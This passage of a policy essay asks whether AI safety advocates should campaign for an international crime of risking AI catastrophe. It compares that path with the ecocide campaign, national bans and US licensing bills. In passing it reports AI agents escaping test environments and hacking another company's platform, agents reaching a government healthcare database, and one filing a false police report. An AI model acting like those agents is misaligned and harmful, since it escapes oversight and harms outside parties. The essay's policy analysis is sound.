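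One of several replies from her readers pointed out that many proposals already set limits on computing power, and she conceded that her claim had been too broad. MIRI's draft, for example, would ban any training run above 10^24 operations and require developers to report runs above 10^22. It would also require inspection of any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips. At full capacity, 16 H100s would take two years to reach 10^24 operations, while a company with 10,000 could get there in little more than a day. A judge could apply such a rule using the electricity bill and purchase records.

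By 2025, developers had already trained about 30 models, starting with GPT-4, using more than 10^25 operations each, ten times MIRI's limit. A prosecutor would have to ask the International Criminal Court, which tries genocide, to convict someone for repeating what OpenAI did in 2023. This illustrates Pearce's worry about heinousness. A computing limit also wouldn't restrict better algorithms. One reader recalled that about four months after OpenAI announced its first "reasoning" model, which works through problems in steps, university researchers could add the same ability to an existing model for less than $5,000.

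Another reader warned that precise rules can fail to achieve their purpose. The American ban on assault weapons listed particular features and magazine sizes but left powerful hunting rifles legal, and in his view it did little to reduce gun deaths. He would prefer that American and Chinese leaders forbid a long list of activities, along with any new route to superintelligence. Hernández thought a ban written this way would fail, because a company's lawyers work from the written text.

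A commenter who works in Tokyo said that Japan's tax authority keeps its rules vague, publishes answers to companies' questions and punishes bad-faith avoidance even where the text seems to allow it. That approach might suit an AI regulator, but it couldn't work at the ICC, whose judges must resolve ambiguity in favour of the accused. The same rule is a problem for the readers who wanted to start with an overly broad ban and trim it later. Legislators can do that more comfortably with a permit system than with a crime, because people convicted under the broad version would already be in prison before it was narrowed.

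A ban based on a list of dangerous abilities may cover systems that already exist. The Sanders and Casar bill in the United States bans any system with a "precursor characteristic" that could lead to superintelligence, and the first of the six listed is the ability to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) points out that the sponsors say in their own press release that today's models can already do this. The criminal penalties apply to reckless violations as well as deliberate ones. Perhaps the sponsors do want to ban existing systems, but a diplomat trying to win 84 votes would find such a ban much harder to sell than a ban on something nobody has built.

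MIRI's treaty is an attempt to combine the two methods. It defines superintelligence by outcome, as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, and assumes that anyone who trains a model above the limits without permission is aiming at superintelligence. Governments can make that assumption about one another in a treaty, but a criminal court can't easily make it about a defendant, and Article 67 of the Rome Statute expressly protects the accused from having to disprove part of the case.

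A more workable offence would be knowingly breaking a limit that an international body had set to prevent a catastrophe. The prosecutor would have to prove the size of the training run and that the defendant knew the limit, but not how dangerous AI is. The body and its limits would have to exist first, so the crime would probably have to come after a treaty. The ecocide campaign, by contrast, could ask for a crime before there was any general treaty against destroying nature.

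### A calendar

The ecocide campaign's dates give some idea of how long each step might take. This table shows the time from November 2020, when the Foundation was assembling the Panel, to each later step, and applies the same intervals to a hypothetical AI panel that starts work in January 2027.

| Step | Ecocide | Months from the start | AI equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panel publishes a definition | June 2021 | 7 | August 2027 |
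| A national parliament passes a law (Belgium) | February 2024 | 39 | April 2030 |
| States formally propose the crime at the ICC | September 2024 | 46 | November 2030 |
| The national law takes effect | September 2026 | 70 | November 2032 |

The calendar rests on a single campaign, so it is an illustration rather than a forecast. It leaves out France's lesser offence of August 2021, which came too soon after the definition to have been much influenced by it. It also stops before the hardest step, adoption by the ICC's members. If they adopted ecocide as a crime in December 2030, as some experts hope, that would be 121 months after the start. On the same schedule, they would adopt an AI risk crime in February 2037, and countries would still have to ratify it.

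The ecocide campaign already had a head start when the Panel began. Ten years had passed since Higgins first proposed a definition, and Vanuatu had raised ecocide at the Assembly of States Parties. AI campaigners have no such government behind them, but politicians pay far more attention to AI than they did to ecocide in 2020. ControlAI first wrote to British lawmakers in December 2024 and got a bill introduced only about 21 months later. A small group can now put a ban before a parliament quickly, though introducing a bill is much easier than passing one, and Belgium's 39 months ended with a law.

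Even the earliest of these dates looks late given how fast the technology is changing. Seventy months before December 2026, the release of ChatGPT was almost two years away. Reason cites an estimate by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, that Anthropic's models were recently improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. If that pace held, the 46 months before a formal proposal would bring as much progress as nearly eight years at the earlier rate. The estimate covers one company and one kind of task, and progress could slow. But a panel that listed dangerous abilities in August 2027 would have to expect ordinary products to have some of them by the time a state submitted the panel's text.

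MIRI's treaty deals with this by letting the head of a new international agency tighten the limits immediately, for up to thirty days, before the agency's governing council has to approve the change. A crime could refer to these changing limits, as long as developers had fair notice of the new ones. The treaty could still come too late. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2026), the published version of MIRI's proposal, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues believe the treaty would be enough to prevent superintelligence "if implemented today", but warn that advances in AI could weaken it.

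### Who might sponsor it, and where

Among the national debates reviewed, only Britain's includes anything close to a case for sponsoring an international crime. The MPs and peers who wrote to Andy Burnham in support of Sobel's bill also asked him to use Britain's G20 presidency to build "a coalition of the willing" behind an international agreement. Stan reports that the signatories included 15 former ministers and Robin Butler, a former head of the civil service. Britain would be a valuable sponsor because it belongs to the ICC and has a leading laboratory, so it would bear some of the burden itself. But the signatories want a treaty or a ban, not an international crime, and the government has refused to support even the domestic version.

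A small state would be closer to the ecocide model. It has a full vote at the ICC, no AI industry to protect and much to gain in reputation from leading on a new subject. Vanuatu knows the procedure better than any other state, but already has proposals on ecocide and aggression to pursue there. Austria would be a natural government to approach because it has led United Nations resolutions on autonomous weapons. Neither has publicly signalled that it wants an AI risk crime. Small states also depend on American and Chinese companies for their AI and might fear losing access to it.

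The choice of forum matters as much as the sponsor. An ICC amendment would have to wait behind the ecocide proposal, at a court that is trying to keep its existing members, and it would leave out the United States and China, the countries that matter most. The G20 includes both, but it issues declarations and can't create crimes. Its members usually need consensus, and President Trump has already rejected global control of AI.

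MIRI's footnote points to the planned convention on crimes against humanity. International Commission of Jurists (2026), a briefing by a human rights organisation, explains that genocide and torture each have a global treaty but crimes against humanity appear only in the Rome Statute. States could adopt the convention to fill that gap as soon as 2029, according to Human Rights Watch (2025), so governments would still be negotiating if an AI definition were finished in August 2027. But the definition would not fit a convention about attacks on civilians. Training a model, like building a cheap dam, may endanger civilians but is not an attack on them. Governments that have spent years on the convention would also have little reason to endanger it by adding AI.

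The best fit is probably a separate treaty under which each member promises to make certain AI work a crime in its own law. National courts would hold the trials, so no country would have to accept the ICC's jurisdiction. The Chemical Weapons Convention works this way, and the United States and China both belong to it. MIRI's proposed agreement of November 2025 follows roughly the same pattern. It would begin with the United States and China, which would exchange information and test ways of checking each other's data centres before accepting firm limits. Other countries would join later.

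An AI treaty of this kind would reverse the ecocide strategy. Stop Ecocide started with small countries that were easy to reach and hoped that the large ones would eventually feel pressure to follow. The AI treaty needs the two most powerful governments from the start, and a small advocacy group has less influence over them than over almost any others. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for their agreement does not yet exist.

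## Should AI safety advocates campaign for such a crime?

A campaign that will probably lose can still be worth running if asking for the law does some good and has few drawbacks. Most of the case for an AI risk crime relies on this argument. The United States and China are unlikely to accept such a crime soon, so its supporters have to argue that the definition and the public debate would be useful in the meantime.

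### The value of the message

In many countries, a person who knowingly exposes a neighbour to a one-in-ten chance of death commits a crime. Some AI executives think their industry exposes everyone to a similar risk, but they face no comparable charge. Governments that adopted an AI risk crime would be declaring that it is wrong to risk mass death, even if the people taking the risk mean well and no disaster follows.

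Rebecca Hamilton, a law professor at American University, has considered whether a message like this can justify a new international crime. In *Criminalizing Ecocide*, a law journal article with the same title as Mehta's interview, Hamilton (2025) tests the ecocide proposal against five purposes of international criminal law: deterrence, retribution, an accurate historical record, reconciliation and public condemnation. She finds that only condemnation transfers easily to ecocide. Deterrence needs a real chance of prosecution, but the ICC issued only 56 arrest warrants in its first 22 years. A trial might also leave a poor historical record. Judges could convict cocoa farmers in Ghana of destroying a forest without discussing the foreign demand for chocolate. Similarly, the trial of an AI executive might leave out the investors and ministers who urged the company to go faster.

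Hamilton concludes that an ecocide law may protect the environment less in the short term than its supporters hope, but that a clear message could still make the effort worthwhile. This is weaker support for an AI campaign than it seems, because she admits in a footnote to some doubt about whether the message alone is worth the effort, and leaves that question for another article. She is also mainly advising a campaign that already exists, whereas AI campaigners have yet to decide whether to start one.

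She also warns that supporters of ecocide law don't agree on what it condemns. Indigenous communities, farmers and businesses can all support it while the wording is ambiguous, but the first trial would expose their differences. An AI risk crime has less of this problem because its victims would be people. Its supporters could still disagree about whether the wrong is building superintelligence at all or building it carelessly. ControlAI wants nobody to build it, while the Future of Life Institute's statement would allow it under certain conditions. Both groups could endorse a crime of "knowingly risking catastrophe" and then disagree about whether the first defendant with a good safety record was guilty.

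### Something to cite, and something to have ready

A definition could help people inside AI companies before any state adopted it. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) quotes two of the employees who endorsed the American bill. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe of OpenAI said of superintelligence that "we shouldn't be playing such games". Swante Scholz of Google DeepMind thinks an existential catastrophe is the most likely result of the industry's current path.

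These two were willing to criticise the industry under their own names. Others could raise concerns inside their companies without having to win an argument about the probability of extinction. A more cautious colleague could tell her manager that a panel of eminent lawyers considers a certain kind of work criminal, and ask for a different assignment. A company lawyer could cite the panel's text when asking for another month of safety tests.

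Writing the definition would probably take few resources, as it seems to have done for ecocide. Getting states to adopt it is far harder, since Stop Ecocide has lobbied for nine years and is still well short of 84 votes. The ease of drafting is therefore a good reason to commission a text, but not to campaign for its adoption.

A finished text would be most useful after a disaster, when politicians want to act quickly. American politics has already moved fast after smaller incidents. In June 2026, two members of Congress proposed a draft law that would have overridden state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). In July, hundreds of AI agents escaped from their test environments at OpenAI and hacked another company's platform. By early December, Congress had three serious bills that would let the government block dangerous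 models, none of which would override stronger state laws. The incidents were probably one cause among several, but lawmakers' views can clearly change within six months.

After a larger disaster, legislators might use whatever draft they could find. ControlAI wrote its bill without the pressure of such a disaster, and the bill could still send the technical director of a hospital security company to prison for life. Lawyers who had to write a bill in a week would probably make worse mistakes.

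### Miotti's case for a ban

ControlAI's founder, Miotti (2026), makes a broader argument for prohibition in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*. He argues that nobody knows how to control AI much smarter than people, and that AI's abilities are improving faster than research on control. He cites an estimate by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that scientists understand perhaps 3% of what happens inside AI models. Even if one company found a way to control superintelligence, another could build an uncontrolled version. Miotti therefore wants the United States to ban superintelligence at home and lead a coalition that would respond to violations elsewhere with export controls, sanctions and intelligence cooperation.

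He thinks governments could enforce this now because the largest data centres use as much power as small cities and are easy to see from space. The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, used free satellite images to follow the construction of one in the United Arab Emirates. But within a few years, better chips and algorithms could make superintelligence so cheap to build that nobody could monitor it.

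If Miotti is right about the danger, he has a good argument for a ban but a poor one for copying Stop Ecocide. His measures put pressure on governments and supply chains, and he doesn't mention personal criminal liability. The period in which he thinks monitoring is possible could also end before the ICC had finished debating an amendment. In his plan, a crime would mainly help each member of the coalition control its own companies.

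His comparison with nuclear weapons is also less encouraging than he suggests. As he notes, nobody has detonated one in a conflict since 1945, but nine countries have them today, and by his account a single superintelligence could be fatal.

### Will companies stop looking for danger?

If conviction depends on what a developer knew, developers may best protect themselves by knowing less. A recent lawsuit makes this worry more concrete. *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026) reports that four American nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business on 12 November. The nonprofits want a San Francisco court to stop the companies from developing or deploying new models. They say the companies have broken California's unfair competition law by endangering public health and interfering with other people's property, such as computer systems.

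The case is civil, so nobody could go to prison, but the plaintiffs rely heavily on the executives' own words. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) quotes Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, who wrote in 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. It also cites Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that the future of AI goes "really, really badly", and a warning Anthropic gave investors two days before the filing that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident.

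A prosecutor could use the same statements to show that a defendant knew of the risk. A careful lawyer would tell a chief executive to stop giving such estimates, and might advise against commissioning studies that could produce alarming results. Losing this information would hurt the public more in AI than in mining, because outsiders can test a river for poison, but much of what anyone knows about dangerous behaviour in unreleased models comes from the companies that build them.

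The lawsuit is only three weeks old, and there is no good evidence yet that it has made companies less candid. Companies also can't withdraw every warning, because a company that sells shares to the public has to disclose serious risks. The quotations would be weaker evidence in a criminal trial than they seem. Amodei was talking about AI in general and put the chance of a good outcome at 75%. A prosecutor would have to prove that he knew a particular decision by his own company was likely to cause a catastrophe.

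Lawmakers could reduce the incentive to stay ignorant by making it an offence for developers not to run certain tests and keep the results. ControlAI's draft goes some way towards this by penalising developers who ignore required precautions or hide information. Lawmakers could also promise that if a company promptly reported a dangerous test result, prosecutors would not use the report against it. Some guilty people might escape punishment, but regulators would learn more. However, this version of the crime would need a regulator to decide which tests to require.

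### Will lesser harms look acceptable?

The legal scholars Cusato and Jones (2023) argue in *The ‘imbroglio’ of ecocide* that a crime reserved for the gravest damage can make everyday damage look legitimate. In their view, criminal trials concentrate on spectacular events and a handful of guilty people, and neglect slow harm, such as the pollution that builds up around mines in poorer countries. Once courts have punished a few executives, everyone else can treat the problem as solved.

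Stop Ecocide cites deep-sea mining as a reason for an ecocide law, but the international body that regulates the seabed is drafting rules that would make such mining lawful. Under the Panel's definition, a prosecutor would then have to show that the damage clearly outweighed the benefits, which include metals for electric car batteries. If the prosecutor lost, mining companies could present the verdict as approval.

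An AI risk crime would have an even higher threshold, since it would cover only catastrophes. Irreplaceable Education Fund and the other plaintiffs list several recent incidents that would fall far below it. For instance, AI agents gained access to an Australian government healthcare database, and one submitted a false report to the Philadelphia police. A company responsible for incidents like these could truthfully say it had complied with the law on catastrophic risk.

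Supporters of ecocide law usually reply that it is one imperfect tool among several. Cusato and Jones find this reply unsatisfying, partly because people who make it often insist that the court's work is law and not politics. Everyday criminal law offers a better answer. Murder carries a longer sentence than assault, but few people conclude that assault is acceptable, because assault is a crime too. The objection is therefore strongest where no rules cover the lesser harms, which is a reason not to campaign only for an AI risk crime.

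It is also hard to test. The closest Cusato and Jones come to evidence is the example of human rights standards for business, which they say companies have used to claim ethical credentials while changing little. They don't show that a new international crime has ever made people more tolerant of smaller offences.

### Is prison the wrong threat?

Prison terms might put off lawmakers who would accept inspections, but leaving them out doesn't make an AI bill easy to pass. The bill that Sanders and Casar introduced has little chance in the current Congress, and milder bills have also struggled. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that none of the 11 had reached the House floor by 17 September.

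Selective prosecution is a more serious concern. Hamilton points out that in its first two decades the ICC mostly pursued African officials and rebel leaders. She fears that ecocide prosecutors would likewise charge defendants with little political power rather than wealthy businessmen with American passports. A prosecutor enforcing an AI law might charge the head of a small laboratory but not the company that supplies the country's army.

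A national government might also use the crime against a company it dislikes. Governments can already act quickly without a new crime. Miotti describes how the Trump administration used export controls to bar foreigners from using two Anthropic models, which forced the company to disable both. Whatever the merits of that decision, a vaguely worded crime would also let officials threaten prison. A measurable limit and an independent prosecutor would leave less room for abuse.

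Hamilton also describes how a company could dismiss an indicted leader, distance itself from the case and carry on much as before. Lawmakers could prevent this by punishing the company too, as the American and British bills on superintelligence would, but the ICC cannot try companies.

A broad ban on dangerous abilities could also criminalize useful safety research. Safety researchers sometimes train a model to deceive people, for example, to find out whether their monitoring would catch it. The threat of prosecution might drive away the staff who worry most about breaking the law, who are probably among the most careful. If they resign and their bolder colleagues stay, the laboratory becomes more dangerous. Lawmakers could license safety research, but they would again need a regulator to decide who qualifies.

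### Three uses of the same staff

A small organisation with five people to spare for the next two years would have to choose between campaigning for a new international crime, a new national offence, and non-criminal rules such as licensing and audits.

| Goal | Speed | Reach over leading developers | Harm if it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| International crime | On ecocide's timetable, a formal proposal in late 2030 and adoption in 2037 | Weak, because the US and China are outside the ICC | Mostly lost time, though governments could cite a defeat as proof that the world had rejected the idea |
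| National offence | Lawmakers have introduced bills in Britain and the US, but neither is close to passing | Strong in the US; in Britain, mainly Google DeepMind | The cause may look extreme, or a badly drafted law may stop safety research |
| Non-criminal rules | Three serious US bills, one of which would take 18 months to have most of its effect | Strong in the US, including before a model's release | A weak law may block a stronger one |

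*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three American bills. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to oversee evaluations of advanced AI. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get official approval before releasing an advanced model. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the mildest, with no binding federal safety standards.

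The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would go furthest. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models harm outsiders in ways nobody intended. The regulator could also limit how fast a company's models improve and require human oversight. Hashim and colleagues say these powers would in effect let the regulator ban fully automated AI research.

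The bill's biggest weakness is its timing. The government could issue emergency orders to halt dangerous work almost immediately, but most of the other measures would take 18 months to start. If Congress passed the bill in June 2027, those measures would begin in December 2028. That is slow for AI, though still almost two years before any state would propose an international AI crime if the campaign followed ecocide's timetable. A national ban could take effect sooner if it passed, since Stan reports that the pause in the Sanders and Casar bill would start at once.

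Campaigning for non-criminal rules carries the greatest risk if it goes wrong, because a weak statute could leave the law worse than it was, whereas an unsuccessful ICC campaign would leave it unchanged. Lawmakers introduced the FRONTIER Act in July partly to avoid a patchwork of state regulations, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). It would have required audits and incident reports, but states might have lost the power to go further. Anthropic has since circulated its own draft. Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that this draft is weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make it harder to stop a dangerous release than it is today. He also fears that it could prevent stronger regulation later.

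That risk is a reason to put more people on American legislation, because somebody has to read the drafts and oppose the bad clauses. Democrats will control Congress from January, so the next two years may offer an unusually good opportunity, although President Trump could veto what they pass. If the five people know Washington, most of them should probably work there. A British team like ControlAI's has contacts at Westminster that it can't easily transfer, so it may do more good by revising the Sobel bill so that the government could accept it.

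They could still use criminal law. A licensing law could make it a crime to release a model without approval or to lie to an inspector. Prosecutors could prove such offences without calculating the odds of extinction. Sanders and Casar already combine the two approaches. Their proposed agency would monitor advanced systems and supervise the removal of dangerous abilities, and people who evaded the rules could go to prison. Meanwhile, one of the five, or a sympathetic law school, could organise a panel to write an international definition and keep it ready.

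### What the answer depends on

This division of effort assumes that the danger could come soon. If a catastrophe were equally likely in each of the 20 years from 2027, American rules that took effect at the end of 2028 would be in force for 90% of that period. An ICC crime adopted in 2037 could bind its first members in 2038 and would be in force for 45% of it. If all the danger fell in the first ten years, the figures would be 80% and zero. These percentages measure only timing, and neither law would remove all the risk while in force. Someone who expects superintelligence in the 2040s has much more reason to work for a slow international norm than someone who expects it by 2030.

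People also disagree about whether AI developers would respond to stigma. The executives in the lawsuit have said publicly that their technology could destroy humanity, yet they continued to build it, so a law based on the same danger might not shame them. On the other hand, Swenson reports that some chief executives support slowing down so that safety measures can catch up. If competition keeps them building, a rule that binds their rivals would help more than a moral rebuke.

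Their employees may be easier to influence, because they can find other work. A campaign could ask a few hundred of them in an anonymous survey whether they would refuse work that an international panel had defined as criminal. If hardly anyone said yes, the case for creating a crime that nobody prosecutes would be much weaker.

It is also unclear whether criminal and regulatory campaigns help each other. A demand for 20-year prison terms may make licensing look moderate, or make everyone who worries about AI look extreme. Congress's recent history fits either view. The strongest regulatory bills appeared about ten weeks after Sanders and Casar proposed their ban, but the lawsuit and the midterm elections came in between. The Alliance for Secure AI, one of the plaintiffs, had been wary of the ban but seven weeks later asked a court to freeze new models, so at least one group can evidently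 reject one drastic measure and support another. Before choosing between the two kinds of campaign, advocates could ask the congressional staff drafting the SAFE AI Act whether the proposed ban has made their job easier or harder.
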